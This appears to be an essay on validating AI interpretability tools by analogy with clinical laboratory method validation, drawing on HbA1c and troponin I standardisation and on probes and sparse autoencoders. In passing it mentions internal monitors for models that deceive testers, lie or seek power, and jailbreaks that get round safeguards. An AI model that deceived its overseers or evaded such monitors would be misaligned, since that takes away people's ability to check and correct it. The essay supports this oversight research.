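# Limits of the clinical-chemistry analogy for validating interpretability tools

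## Method validation, interpretability tools and the four objections

Clinical chemistry is the branch of laboratory medicine that measures substances in blood, urine and other body fluids, such as glucose to diagnose diabetes or troponin to detect damage to the heart muscle. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between the input and the output. Both fields produce readings of things nobody can see directly, and people may act on those readings. A doctor starts treatment because of a glucose value, and an AI company might delay a model's release because an internal reading suggests that the model is deceiving its testers.

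Clinical laboratories have an established procedure, called method validation, for showing that a test is good enough to support a clinical decision. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Much of the laboratory procedure deals with problems that interpretability researchers also have, such as false readings and results that differ from one group to the next, which is a reason to borrow it. But the two fields may differ in ways that make it worthless for interpretability. There are four objections of this kind, each to a different step of the procedure.

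### What a laboratory must show

Chemists distinguish the analyte, the substance a test should detect or quantify, from the measurand, the quantity a measurement should determine. For example, glucose is an analyte, while the concentration of glucose in a fasting patient's blood plasma is a measurand. Hibbert, Korte and Örnemark (2021), in *Metrological and quality concepts in analytical chemistry (IUPAC Recommendations 2021)*, call it an error to use the name of the substance for the measurand, because a substance is not a quantity. The distinction matters because two laboratories that both "measure glucose", one in whole blood and one in plasma, will get different numbers from the same patient even if neither makes a mistake. The same recommendations also allow a laboratory to define a measurand by the measuring procedure, but then only values from that procedure are comparable with each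 other.

The laboratory also needs an intended use, which specifies the question, the population and the decision that the result will serve. Hibbert and colleagues describe how the laboratory translates a customer's request into an analytical requirement, a statement of how well the method has to perform.

Accuracy has two parts, bias and imprecision. Suppose a laboratory measures a control sample containing 5.0 mmol/L of glucose five times and gets 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. The average is 5.2, so the method reads 4% too high. This systematic error is the bias. The readings also scatter around their average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, or 3% of the mean (a percentage called the coefficient of variation, or CV). This random error is the imprecision. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the bias. To find the bias, the laboratory needs a reference material,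 which is a sample with an established value. The sample must also be commutable, meaning that it behaves in the test as real patients' samples do.

Selectivity is the ability to pick out the analyte from everything else in the sample. Hibbert and colleagues use arsenic to show how it can fail. One kind of mass spectrometer distinguishes elements by the mass-to-charge ratio of their ions, which is 75 for arsenic. If the sample contains chloride, chlorine can combine with argon to form an ion with the same ratio. This raises the arsenic reading, with no sign of the error in the reading itself.

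The measuring range is the span of values over which the error stays acceptable. Its lower end differs from the limit of detection, which is the smallest true amount that a laboratory can reliably tell from zero. By the IUPAC default, a laboratory sets its detection threshold so that a sample without the substance exceeds it 5% of the time. The limit of detection is then the true amount that would give a result below that threshold 5% of the time.

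Finally, the laboratory needs acceptance limits for how much error it will tolerate. *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs* (Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual figures. For small drug molecules, repeat measurements should vary by less than 15%, or 20% at the bottom of the range. For biomarkers, measured characteristics that indicate a biological state, the default is 25%, or 30% at the bottom. In routine work, a laboratory runs control samples alongside the patients' samples, and under a common rule it accepts the batch if at least four of six controls fall within the limit.

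Critics of that rule rightly object that a batch can pass with a third of its controls outside the limit, in which case perhaps a third of the patients' results are outside it too. Cummings and colleagues would rather set the limit on total error, which combines bias and imprecision, and calculate how many future measurements are likely to stay within it.

### Two tracks that have to meet

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines method validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use are fulfilled". Cummings and colleagues think people often overlook an implication of this definition, which is that validation must have two parts. The laboratory decides what the method is for and what performance would be good enough, and it also measures the method's performance. The critical step is comparing the measured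 performance with the requirements set beforehand.

A laboratory that compares its figures with a standard limit without asking what the results are for has not validated the method in ISO's sense, even if every figure passes. It has learned only that the equipment works, which is useful for finding faults.

Method validation has five stages. First, the laboratory defines the purpose and picks a candidate assay (laboratory test). Second, it gathers the reagents, writes a validation plan and decides what class of assay it has. Third, it runs the experiments, judges whether the assay is fit for purpose and writes an operating procedure. Fourth, it tries the assay on samples from an actual clinical study, where problems with collection and storage tend to show up. Fifth, it puts the assay into routine use, with regular quality control and proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends many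 laboratories the same samples without disclosing the values. If a problem arises at any stage, the laboratory may have to return to an earlier one.

How strict validation must be depends on what decisions depend on the result. Kohn and Ivy (2016), in *Confronting the Care Delivery Challenges Arising from Precision Medicine*, sort the biomarkers in cancer trials into three categories. Doctors use integral biomarkers to choose patients or treatments, so these need the strictest standards and, where patient care depends on them, a certified laboratory. Researchers use integrated biomarkers to test a hypothesis within the trial, with a view to using them later in treatment decisions. They use exploratory biomarkers only to describe, or to screen for effects not yet established. Interpretability tools could span a similar range. A tool that automatically blocks a user's request would sit near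 the integral end, and a tool that helps a researcher guess where to look next would sit at the exploratory end.

### When the question keeps changing

The procedure so far assumes that the laboratory knows its question and that the question won't change. *Recommendations on fit-for-purpose criteria to establish quality management for microphysiological systems* (Pamies, Ekert and colleagues, 2024) covers a field where the question does change. Microphysiological systems are small tissue models grown from living cells, such as a miniature liver or a set of connected tissues on a chip. Researchers might use the same liver model to study how the body breaks down a drug one year and how an antiviral works the next.

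Classical validation, as toxicologists practise it, establishes that a method is reliable, relevant and predictive, and can take up to ten years. It suits fairly simple questions that don't change, such as whether a chemical irritates the eye. Anyone who improves a formally validated method has to validate it again, which would nearly halt progress in a young field.

Fit-for-purpose validation requires a laboratory to show only that a method is reliable and relevant enough to answer one specific question. Pamies and colleagues would also replace the verdict of "validated" or "not validated" with levels of readiness, so a method might be ready for screening chemicals but not yet ready to support a regulator's decision. If the reagents, equipment or cell source change, the laboratory may have to qualify the method again.

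When a method can't be fully validated in advance, most of the validation has to happen within each experiment. Each run includes positive controls (cases in which the method should respond) and negative controls (cases in which it should not). The laboratory decides beforehand what results the controls must give and what it will do if they don't, such as discarding the data. It also compares the controls with records of earlier runs to catch drift. Pamies and colleagues call this in-process validation. It is weaker than the name implies, because good controls can show that today's run worked about as well as earlier ones but not that the controls resemble the unknown samples.

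Under both accounts, a laboratory must still state the purpose first, even though "fit-for-purpose" can suggest looser standards. If the purpose is vague, validation fails just as it would under the classical approach.

### Four classes of assay

What a laboratory can check depends on the type of assay. The biomarker literature therefore classifies assays by what their reported values are based on, and Cummings and colleagues list what a laboratory should establish for each class.

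| Class | What stands behind the result | Example | What the laboratory must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive quantitative | A fully characterised standard that represents the biomarker | Mass spectrometry | Accuracy, including bias and precision; sensitivity, specificity, range, behaviour on dilution |
| Relative quantitative | A standard that represents the biomarker only in part | Antibody-based assay of a protein | Bias and precision, but not accuracy; sensitivity, specificity, range, behaviour on dilution |
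| Quasi-quantitative | No standard, only a continuous signal | Quantitative RT-PCR, which measures genetic material | Precision, sensitivity, specificity, range |
| Qualitative | A category or a yes/no answer | Staining a tissue slice for a protein | Sensitivity and specificity |

Only the definitive class supports a full claim of accuracy. An antibody-based assay does not qualify because the purified protein in the calibrator may differ from the protein in a patient, which can bind to other molecules, fold differently or break into fragments. Laboratories can check for such differences by testing parallelism. They measure a patient's sample at several dilutions and multiply each result by its dilution factor. If the assay responds to the patient's protein as it does to the calibrator, the corrected values agree, and a common criterion is a coefficient of variation below 30%. If the values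 diverge, the assay is probably responding to something other than what the calibrator contains.

Even that is not possible for a quasi-quantitative assay. Cummings and colleagues describe a test for DNA fragments released by dying cells. The kit includes a positive control but no standard, so the readout is only the amount of light the sample absorbs. The control is of limited value because it is in a buffer solution rather than in blood. The laboratory therefore did most of the validation during the clinical study, measuring patients' samples a second time to see whether the results held. Cummings and colleagues note the awkward consequence that an assay with fewer properties to verify in advance may have to enter the clinic sooner, because its validation can only be finished there.

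For a yes/no test, the laboratory relies mainly on positive and negative controls. If no earlier validation data exist, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends at least 50 positive and 50 negative specimens, with testing spread over 10 to 20 days.

The word "sensitivity" repeatedly causes confusion. *Parallelism in Neurodegenerative Biomarker Tests* (2025) warns that laboratories use it differently in analytical and clinical contexts. Clinicians mean the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. Analysts often mean the smallest amount the method can detect. Hibbert and colleagues reject that usage and define sensitivity as the slope of the calibration curve. AI researchers nearly always use the clinical meaning, and often call it the true-positive rate.

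### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict what comes next. The intermediate numbers are its activations. At any given layer and position in the text, they form a vector **a**, often with thousands of entries.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors to detect a property. The usual kind is linear. It computes a score *s* = **w**·**a** + *b*, with the weights **w** and the constant *b* learned from labelled examples, and flags the input if *s* exceeds a threshold. A typical claim would be that a probe at a certain layer can tell requests for help with a cyberattack from ordinary programming questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may not use the information a probe can read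 out of it. The paper cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task never required, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for behaviour. In laboratory terms, the raw score looks quasi-quantitative, because it is a continuous signal with no certified standard behind it. Adding a threshold makes the probe a qualitative test.

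A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

**a** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Each **d** is a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. For any given input, nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons mostly respond to a mix of unrelated things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher might use an SAE to claim that a certain feature is active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and rarely elsewhere. The SAE doesn't establish that the model's activity divides up in this way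 and no other, and Hu and colleagues stress that the decomposition isn't unique.

Interventions go beyond reading activations by changing them while the model runs. A researcher can delete a component (ablation), copy in values from another input (patching) or push activations along a chosen direction (steering), then observe how the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the bridge feature, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This supports the causal claim that changing the feature changes what the model writes, but it leaves open what the feature does in normal operation. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers remove attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate. The measured effect then combines the loss of the heads with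 the rest of the network's response to that loss.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) turns this sort of distinction into a grading scheme, with rungs for different types of evidence. Probing in a live monitoring system is on rung 1, association. An evaluation of SAE features that also swaps activations between inputs mixes rungs 1 and 2, because swapping is an intervention. Claims go wrong when their wording implies evidence from a higher rung than the method provides.

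### Medical and metrological comparisons in writing on AI

Amodei makes the best-known medical comparison, which is with imaging. He wants the equivalent of an accurate MRI scan for AI models, a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding, among other things, tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Developers would use it the way a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to check progress.

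An MRI scan and a blood test are different models for interpretability tools, because a specialist searches a scan, often without knowing what will turn up, while a blood test gives one number for a question fixed in advance. Amodei's check-up covers so many conditions that nobody could validate it as a single method under ISO's definition. Someone would have to split it into separate tests, each with its own question and limits. He doesn't claim that anyone is ready to do that, and he argues against legally mandating such scans for now, partly because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

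Other writers look to metrology, the general science of measurement. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities for AI safety. A committee including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell first drafted it, and more than 100 conference participants discussed it. It states that the study of metrology for AI risk began only recently and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It also finds that benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity, meaning that a test of something abstract, such as deception, may not measure it. Most of this concerns tests of behaviour, but it would apply equally to readings of a model's internals.

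Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, is harsher and calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west". He proposes a formal theory of when a number represents a property. For example, if one system is at least as capable as another, its number should be at least as large, and such a scale exists only if the ordering satisfies certain axioms. He also lists obstacles: ill-defined attributes, systems that change, properties that one can only infer, and behaviour that shifts with context. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't yet provide a usable scale.

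Two researchers have applied measurement language to interpretability. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, treats the tools as instruments that need positive controls, because a broken one returns a plausible number instead of an error message. Chloride in the arsenic test can likewise produce a plausible but false reading. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, reads single neurons directly and argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if it is reported with the population of inputs, the unit, evidence from checks made before use and, for comparisons across training, the smallest change it can resolve.

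Some of Wilam's method closely resembles laboratory practice. Working with Python code and a small model called OpenCoder-1.5B, he shuffles the labels on his prompts to see what the calculation produces when there is nothing real to detect. The resulting distribution is called a null, and a reading counts as genuine only if it exceeds the null's 95th percentile. The IUPAC threshold is set in nearly the same way, so that 5% of samples without the substance exceed it. This is one of nine checks, and Wilam's rules require repeating all nine for each new model.

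*Artificial Intelligence in Laboratory Medicine*, a document from a professional association in the field, is the closest that work from the laboratory side comes to this analogy. It argues that existing laboratory practices, including validation, continuous monitoring and proficiency testing, closely parallel the governance that clinical AI systems need. But this claim is about supervising AI products in hospitals, not about reading their internal states. Extending it to probes and SAEs requires a separate argument.

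### The four objections

The missing-analyte objection holds that AI models contain no equivalent of glucose, which is the same molecule in every patient. No internal quantity called "deception" or "refusal" stays the same from one model to another, so readings from two models never refer to a common thing. The non-uniqueness of SAE features and Perrier's ill-defined attributes both support the objection. If it holds, nobody can specify a measurand that covers more than one model. There would then be no reference material with an established value, so nobody could estimate bias, and different groups would have nothing to trace their results to. Precision could still be estimated, because one can repeat a reading without knowing what it measures.

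Models also change, as companies retrain them, fine-tune them and replace them with larger ones. According to this objection, a tool's performance on one version is not a reliable guide to its performance on the next, because training may have moved or reshaped whatever the tool detects. This would prevent a validated tool from moving into routine use. Laboratories face a mild form of the problem when a reagent changes and they have to requalify a method. The objection is that AI models change so often, or so deeply, that requalifying a tool amounts to validating it again from scratch.

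Another objection is that an interpretability tool's performance figures partly reflect adjustments made by its evaluators, who are often the people who built it. They choose the layer, the training examples, the threshold and the measure of success, sometimes after seeing how each choice turns out. Hu and colleagues note that patching results, for example, vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which metric they use. If the objection is right, the two tracks of validation have merged, and performance can't be compared with requirements fixed beforehand, because the requirements and the tool have been shaping each other. Proficiency testing would also be impossible until an outsider holds samples whose answers the tool's builders don't know.

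The last objection is that few interpretability tools are used often enough, on cases where somebody later learns the right answer, to yield false-positive and false-negative rates. Without those rates, laboratories' acceptance limits and routine monitoring would have no equivalent for these tools. A hospital laboratory may run the same test thousands of times. Its control charts put warning lines at two standard deviations from the usual value and action lines at three, which requires a record long enough to estimate the standard deviation. A company may audit a model only once, before release. Even the modest minimum for a yes/no test requires 50 confirmed positives, and measuring the rate of a rare error takes far more cases. If every model update voids the earlier evidence, those cases must be collected again each time.

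## Glycated haemoglobin and cardiac troponin: laboratory tests with and without a common analyte

The missing-analyte objection assumes that clinical chemists start from a known substance and then build tests for it, which is more or less true of glucose but not of glycated haemoglobin or cardiac troponin I. Doctors were using glycated haemoglobin, the main blood test for long-term control of diabetes, to guide treatment before laboratories had agreed on which molecule it should measure. Different manufacturers' tests for cardiac troponin I, which are used to diagnose heart attacks, still measure different forms of the protein.

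### One name, several analytes

Glucose in the blood slowly attaches to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a patient's average glucose over the past two or three months. Unlike a glucose reading, this share hardly changes after a meal.

However, glucose can attach to haemoglobin in several places. If it attaches to the valine at the start of the β-chain, the product is HbA1c, but it can also attach to about 15 lysines elsewhere in the molecule. *HbA1c*, a 2013 review by Weykamp, describes how the test methods deal with this. Ion-exchange chromatography separates haemoglobin molecules by their electric charge. Affinity chromatography captures haemoglobin with glucose attached at any site. Immunoassays and enzymatic assays react with the glycated end of the β-chain.

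Weykamp accepts that these methods measure different analytes. They can still give a common number, because glucose attaches to the lysines roughly in proportion to HbA1c, and calibration corrects for the difference. The proportion does not hold in some patients, such as the few adults with large amounts of fetal haemoglobin, which contains no β-chain and picks up glucose at about a third of the usual rate. Each 1% of fetal haemoglobin lowers an immunoassay result by about 1% and an affinity result by about 0.7%, and the error becomes serious once fetal haemoglobin exceeds 10–15% of the total.

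The differences between methods became a pressing problem in 1993, when the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) ended after nine years. It showed that the risk of complications in the eyes, kidneys and nerves closely followed patients' HbA1c. Doctors could now set treatment goals, but those goals were based on values from the trial's own method. A blood sample that read 7% at another hospital might have given a different result by the trial's method. According to Little's *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, only half of US laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent in 1993.

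### An interim reference, then a molecule

In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to fix this. It had neither a reference method nor a purified standard. According to NGSP's *Background*, the subcommittee chose the trial's method as an interim reference, partly because a follow-up study was still using it. NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, grew out of this decision. The choice was chemically arbitrary, and other methods might well have isolated HbA1c better, but this method had nine years of data linking its results to patient outcomes.

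Researchers had already tried the simpler solution of giving every laboratory the same calibrator. This worked for some methods but not others, because processing blood into a calibrator can make it behave differently from a fresh sample. The subcommittee therefore left calibration to the manufacturers and had them show that it was accurate by splitting fresh blood samples between their own method and a reference laboratory.

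NGSP began in 1996. A central laboratory set the calibration to the trial's values and monitored other reference laboratories, which worked with the manufacturers. According to Little, 98% of US laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent by 2002. Most methods had a between-laboratory CV below 5%, and their average results were within 0.8 percentage points of the target.

Japan and Sweden had also harmonised their laboratories, each to a different method. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) wanted a reference that did not depend on any country's choice of method. It set up a working group in 1995, according to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022), and in 2002 the group published an approved reference method.

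The IFCC method is based on a chemical definition of HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose attached to the valine at the start of the β-chain. An enzyme cuts a fragment six amino acids long from the start of each β-chain. The laboratory then separates the fragments and measures those with and without glucose, using mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis. Since 2007 the IFCC has expressed the result as millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol).

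By this definition the older methods had been reading high. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* puts the gap between the US and IFCC scales at 1.5 to 2 percentage points over the whole range, and gives the equation that links them:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

The same page has equations for the Japanese and Swedish scales. A sample at 53 mmol/mol (5.3% by the IFCC method) would have been reported as 7.0% in the United States, 6.6% in Japan and 6.1% in Sweden. Since 7% is a common treatment target, a Swedish doctor who applied an American guideline without converting the result would have thought this patient was comfortably below the target.

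Because of the constant 2.152, blood with no HbA1c would still read about 2% on the US scale if the line held all the way down. Weykamp attributes the difference between the scales' precision goals to the poor specificity of the US reference method. For example, a scatter of 1.6 mmol/mol around 53 is a CV of 3%, but on the US scale the same scatter is 0.15 points around 7.0, a CV of only 2.1%. The extra 2 points in the denominator lower the CV without making the measurement more precise, so a CV means little unless the reader knows where the scale has its zero.

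The main diabetes organisations and the IFCC agreed at a meeting in Milan in 2007 that the IFCC method was the only valid anchor and that laboratories should report both units. Countries chose for themselves, and the United States kept its percentages. Because the equation converts between the two units, a laboratory can trace its result to a defined molecule and still use the trial's findings to estimate the risk of complications.

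### The chain from pure haemoglobin to a patient's result

A laboratory result is traceable if an unbroken series of calibrations connects it to a reference. The series for HbA1c is as follows.

1. Chemists purify HbA1c and unglycated haemoglobin and mix them in known proportions.
2. A reference laboratory uses these mixtures to calibrate the IFCC method.
3. A network of such laboratories in Europe, Asia and the United States uses the method to assign values to panels of whole blood.
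4. Manufacturers calibrate their own methods against the panels and assign values to the calibrators they sell.
5. A hospital laboratory calibrates its instrument with the manufacturer's product and measures the patient's sample.

Theodorsson (2022) points out in *Harmonization as a method for standardization in Laboratory Medicine* that each step adds some uncertainty, so a shorter chain is better. A calibrator that does not behave like patients' blood can also introduce a bias partway down the chain, which then carries through every later step. NGSP therefore keeps checking the finished product, using fresh samples whose target values come from its reference laboratories.

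These surveys show roughly how much disagreement remains. Little (2013) reports CVs between laboratories of 1.5% to 5.5%, depending on the method, with over 94% of laboratories using methods with CVs below 4%. Ten years later, the average bias of each method was between 0 and 0.37 percentage points (NGSP, 2023). *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* summarises the first EurA1c trial, which sent samples to 2,166 laboratories in 17 European countries. Overall bias was low, though individual laboratories still differed and some countries and methods did better than others. In *Historical developments*, Theodorsson (2022) estimates that the whole effort took about 20 years and counts it among the best examples of its kind.

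HbA1c is an indirect measure of what doctors want to know, which is how much glucose a patient's organs have been exposed to. In a study of 507 people described by NGSP, HbA1c correlated strongly with average glucose from repeated monitoring but left 16% of the variation in average glucose unexplained (r² = 0.84). One reason is that red cells live longer in some people than in others. Weykamp gives the example of a result of 43 mmol/mol, which implies a high risk of diabetes in someone whose red cells die early and a low risk in someone whose cells last longer. The reading may be accurate in both cases. Establishing the analyte settled what the test measures, but doctors still needed the clinical trials to know what a given amount of it implies.

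### A patient just below the limit

An example shows why a traceable value is useful. The American Diabetes Association's diagnostic threshold for diabetes is an HbA1c of 6.5%, according to MLO's *Hemoglobin A1c testing and diabetes management*, or 48 mmol/mol in the conversion table of Diabetes Canada's *Appendix 15*. In this example, a patient's true value is 46 mmol/mol and the laboratory's CV is 3%, the maximum Weykamp recommends for a single laboratory.

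The standard deviation is then 0.03 × 46 = 1.38 mmol/mol. The limit is (48 − 46)/1.38 = 1.45 standard deviations above the true value. If the errors are normally distributed, about 7% of this patient's results will exceed the limit.

Suppose the laboratory also has a bias of +2 mmol/mol. Its results scatter around 48 instead of 46, so half of them exceed the limit. This bias equals 0.18 points on the US scale, well inside the range that NGSP found between methods in 2023.

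| | CV 3% | CV 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 7% above the limit | 1.5% above the limit |
| Bias of +2 mmol/mol | 50% above the limit | 50% above the limit |

A more precise instrument helps a great deal in the first row and not at all in the second. Repeating the test also helps less when there is bias. If the doctor requires two results above the limit, the chance of a false diagnosis falls to about 0.5% without bias, but only to 25% with it. Only a reference material would reveal the bias.

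However, the bias causes this problem only because the limit was set elsewhere. If the laboratory had set its own limit by running the same biased method on people with and without diabetes, that limit would also have been about 2 units higher, and the error would have cancelled out. Hospitals rely on a similar approach for troponin I.

### Troponin I and its many forms

Troponin I is a protein involved in heart muscle contraction. Damaged muscle cells release it, so a raised level in the blood suggests a heart attack. It circulates in several forms. Some of it is bound to other troponins, some is free, and enzymes in the blood cut pieces off it or alter it chemically.

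The usual test is an immunoassay, in which antibodies bind to particular stretches of the protein, called epitopes. Each manufacturer chooses its own antibodies. If an epitope lies near an end of the protein that enzymes tend to remove, the assay will miss the shortened molecules. It will also miss molecules whose epitope is covered by another protein. Two assays can therefore give different results for the same blood, even when both work properly, because they detect different sets of molecules.

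Troponin assays also use different calibrators, which can matter even more. When researchers ran six assays, each with its own calibrator, on blood from seven heart-attack patients, the results differed more than tenfold. Calibrating all six with an artificially assembled complex of the three troponins reduced the spread to threefold. A natural complex extracted from heart tissue, the calibrator most like the troponin in patients' blood, reduced it to 1.4-fold. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of calibrator.

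Sharing one calibrator proved harder in practice. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry tried to standardise the assays with the reference material SRM 2921. According to the association, now called ADLM, the material did not behave like patients' samples in about half the assays then on the market. An IFCC working group later tested 16 assays using pools of patients' serum instead. The most recent candidate is RM 8121, which the IFCC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made from human plasma. ADLM's *The heart of the problem* previews a 2026 conference session on how well RM 8121 suits the assays now in use.

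*Standardization of troponin I measurements* (Panteghini, 2008) proposed solving the problem by redefining what the assays measure. All forms of troponin I share a stretch that stays intact. If every manufacturer used antibodies against that stretch, the mixture of forms would matter much less. The IFCC did something similar for HbA1c when it defined the analyte by one part of a varied molecule. But the IFCC could keep existing HbA1c methods and recalibrate them, whereas Panteghini's proposal requires manufacturers to choose suitable antibodies.

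### Cut-offs that belong to one assay

Until there is a solution, hospitals use a separate decision limit for each assay. The manufacturer measures troponin in a large group of healthy people and sets the limit at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of them exceed. An assay that reads five times higher than another will have a limit about five times higher, so patients above the limit get the same attention whichever assay their hospital uses.

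This works without a common analyte, since a percentile depends only on how one assay ranks people. A hospital can validate its own assay by estimating how often it raises a false alarm and following up patients to find out how many heart attacks it misses. But it can't compare its numbers with those of a hospital that uses a different assay. Tate, in *Standardization capability of cardiac troponin I assays*, warned in 2015 that assay-specific limits could confuse doctors and lead them to misinterpret results. The danger is greatest when a patient moves between hospitals, because a rise between readings is a sign of a heart attack, and a change of assay can cause a rise even when the patient's troponin hasn't changed.

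Troponin T, a related protein, long avoided the problem because a patent left only one manufacturer making the test. Laboratories agreed with each other because they used the same product, although nobody had traced their results to a higher standard. When the manufacturer introduced a more sensitive version, a reading of 10 ng/L on the old assay corresponded to about 30 ng/L on the new one, so results agreed only between laboratories using the same version.

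### What harmonisation can correct

Laboratories that lack a proper reference can still harmonise their results, which means adjusting the assays until they agree on patients' samples. In the procedure Theodorsson describes, an international body collects a panel of human samples, and each manufacturer measures them with its existing calibration. The body assigns a value to every sample, and each manufacturer works out a correction that makes its assay match those values. The manufacturers then measure a second panel to check whether the corrections hold for samples that weren't used to derive them.

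A correction of this kind can remove a difference between assays only if the difference is the same for every patient. Suppose two patients each have 100 units of troponin. In the first, 80 units are intact and 20 are fragments, and in the second, 40 are intact and 60 are fragments. An assay that binds both forms reads 100 for both patients, while an assay that binds only the intact form reads 80 and 40. Multiplying the second assay's results by 1.67 makes the two assays agree on average, so they look harmonised. But the individual readings become 133 and 67, each a third away from the first assay's reading of 100.

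Assays can also agree without being right. Theodorsson cautions against rejecting an assay merely because it disagrees with the others, since it may be better at diagnosing the disease, for example because it detects the form of the protein that matters medically. In that case, he suggests, the experts should reconsider their definition of the measurand. Evidence can then revise the definition, which is quite different from the idea that chemists must have it before they begin.

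### When the calibrator is not the patient's protein

Theodorsson notes that most measurements in laboratory medicine detect a surrogate for the intended substance, and that a calibrator may itself contain only a surrogate. Troponin I is an extreme case. A typical university hospital measures more than 600 quantities, but only about 60 are traceable to the International System of Units. For the rest, a laboratory needs other evidence that its calibrator is a suitable substitute for the substance in patients' blood.

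Parallelism, the dilution test for relative quantitative assays, provides part of this evidence. Suppose a patient's sample reads 40 undiluted, then 25, 16 and 10 after twofold, fourfold and eightfold dilution. Corrected for dilution, the values rise from 40 to 50, 64 and 80. Either the patient's protein differs from the calibrator, or something else in the blood interferes less with the assay as the sample is diluted.

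The common acceptance limit for parallelism, a CV below 30%, is looser than it sounds. These four corrected values have a CV of just under 30%, so the assay would pass even though its corrected result doubles with dilution. It is therefore better to check the trend as well as the CV.

Parallelism also can't detect the error if an antibody binds exactly half of the patient's protein at every dilution, because the corrected values will agree perfectly at half the true amount. Passing the test therefore shows that the assay gives consistent relative values, but not that they are accurate.

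Regulators and laboratory scientists disagree about how to validate biomarker tests. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a guidance, *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers*, that gives drug developers M10 as a starting point. M10 is an international guideline written for measuring drugs in blood. Laboratory scientists criticised the FDA for relying on M10, which excludes biomarkers from its scope, and for saying nothing about context of use, the biomarker field's term for intended use.

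The criticism has a sound technical basis. For a drug, a laboratory can add a known amount to drug-free blood and check that the assay recovers it. But everyone's blood already contains some of a natural protein, and the material the laboratory adds is purified or artificial. Good recovery then shows that the assay can measure the added material, but not necessarily the natural protein. M10 does describe parallelism testing, so a developer who follows it can detect the problem. Its more serious omission is context of use, which is needed to decide how large a mismatch is acceptable.

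### How far validation depends on a common analyte

For HbA1c, laboratories could eventually carry out every step of validation, including estimating bias against an established value and setting a decision limit that holds across methods and countries. But they did not complete the steps in the textbook order. Doctors had evidence that the trial's readings predicted complications before the molecule had an approved reference method, and the US programme had improved agreement between laboratories before it could link its results to such a method. The common analyte was at least as much a result of this work as a precondition for it.

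For troponin I, each manufacturer can state the purpose of its assay, measure its precision, test parallelism, set a cut-off and determine how well it diagnoses heart attacks. Hospitals can monitor the assay in routine use, and outside bodies can compare laboratories that use the same assay. The missing steps are estimating bias against a reference value common to all assays and setting a cut-off that can be transferred between them.

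The missing-analyte objection is therefore too strong if it means that validation can't begin without a common analyte. An interpretability researcher could treat a probe on one model as a separate assay and set its cut-off from that model's readings on ordinary inputs. The objection does hold for any claim that compares readings across models or applies one model's threshold to another.

Blood tests also have the advantage of measuring a substance that exists independently of the test, which the history of HbA1c can make easy to overlook. Troponin enters a heart-attack patient's blood regardless of which assay the hospital uses, if any. Laboratories can split one sample between two assays and know that both received the same molecules, and chemists can purify a protein, weigh it and make a better calibrator years after the first tests. Laboratories and chemists disagreed about which part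 of a physical substance to count. Interpretability researchers can run two probes on identical activations, which is a fair equivalent of splitting a sample, but they cannot yet purify "deception" to determine how much of it each probe should have detected.

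## Sparse autoencoder features: is there a stable quantity across runs and models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are interpretability's closest equivalent to chemical purification, because they separate a mixed activation into features. But SAEs trained separately on the same model often learn different features, which would not happen if the features were components of the model in the way that HbA1c is a component of blood. This disagreement weakens some claims much more than others.

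### What the equations leave open

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation **a** into a list of feature strengths **f**, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

**f** = σ(**Ea** + **c**)

**â** = **Df** + **b**

The columns of the matrix **D** are the feature directions, and the function σ sets negative strengths to zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, averaged over millions of activations:

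*L* = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + α*S*(**f**)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by the constant α, is a penalty for using many features at once, usually the sum of their strengths (an L1 penalty). A newer design, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because it keeps only the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

The loss does not depend on whether a feature corresponds to a concept or on what the model does with the activation, so different dictionaries can have the same loss. The harmless case is reordering the features, which changes only their numbers.

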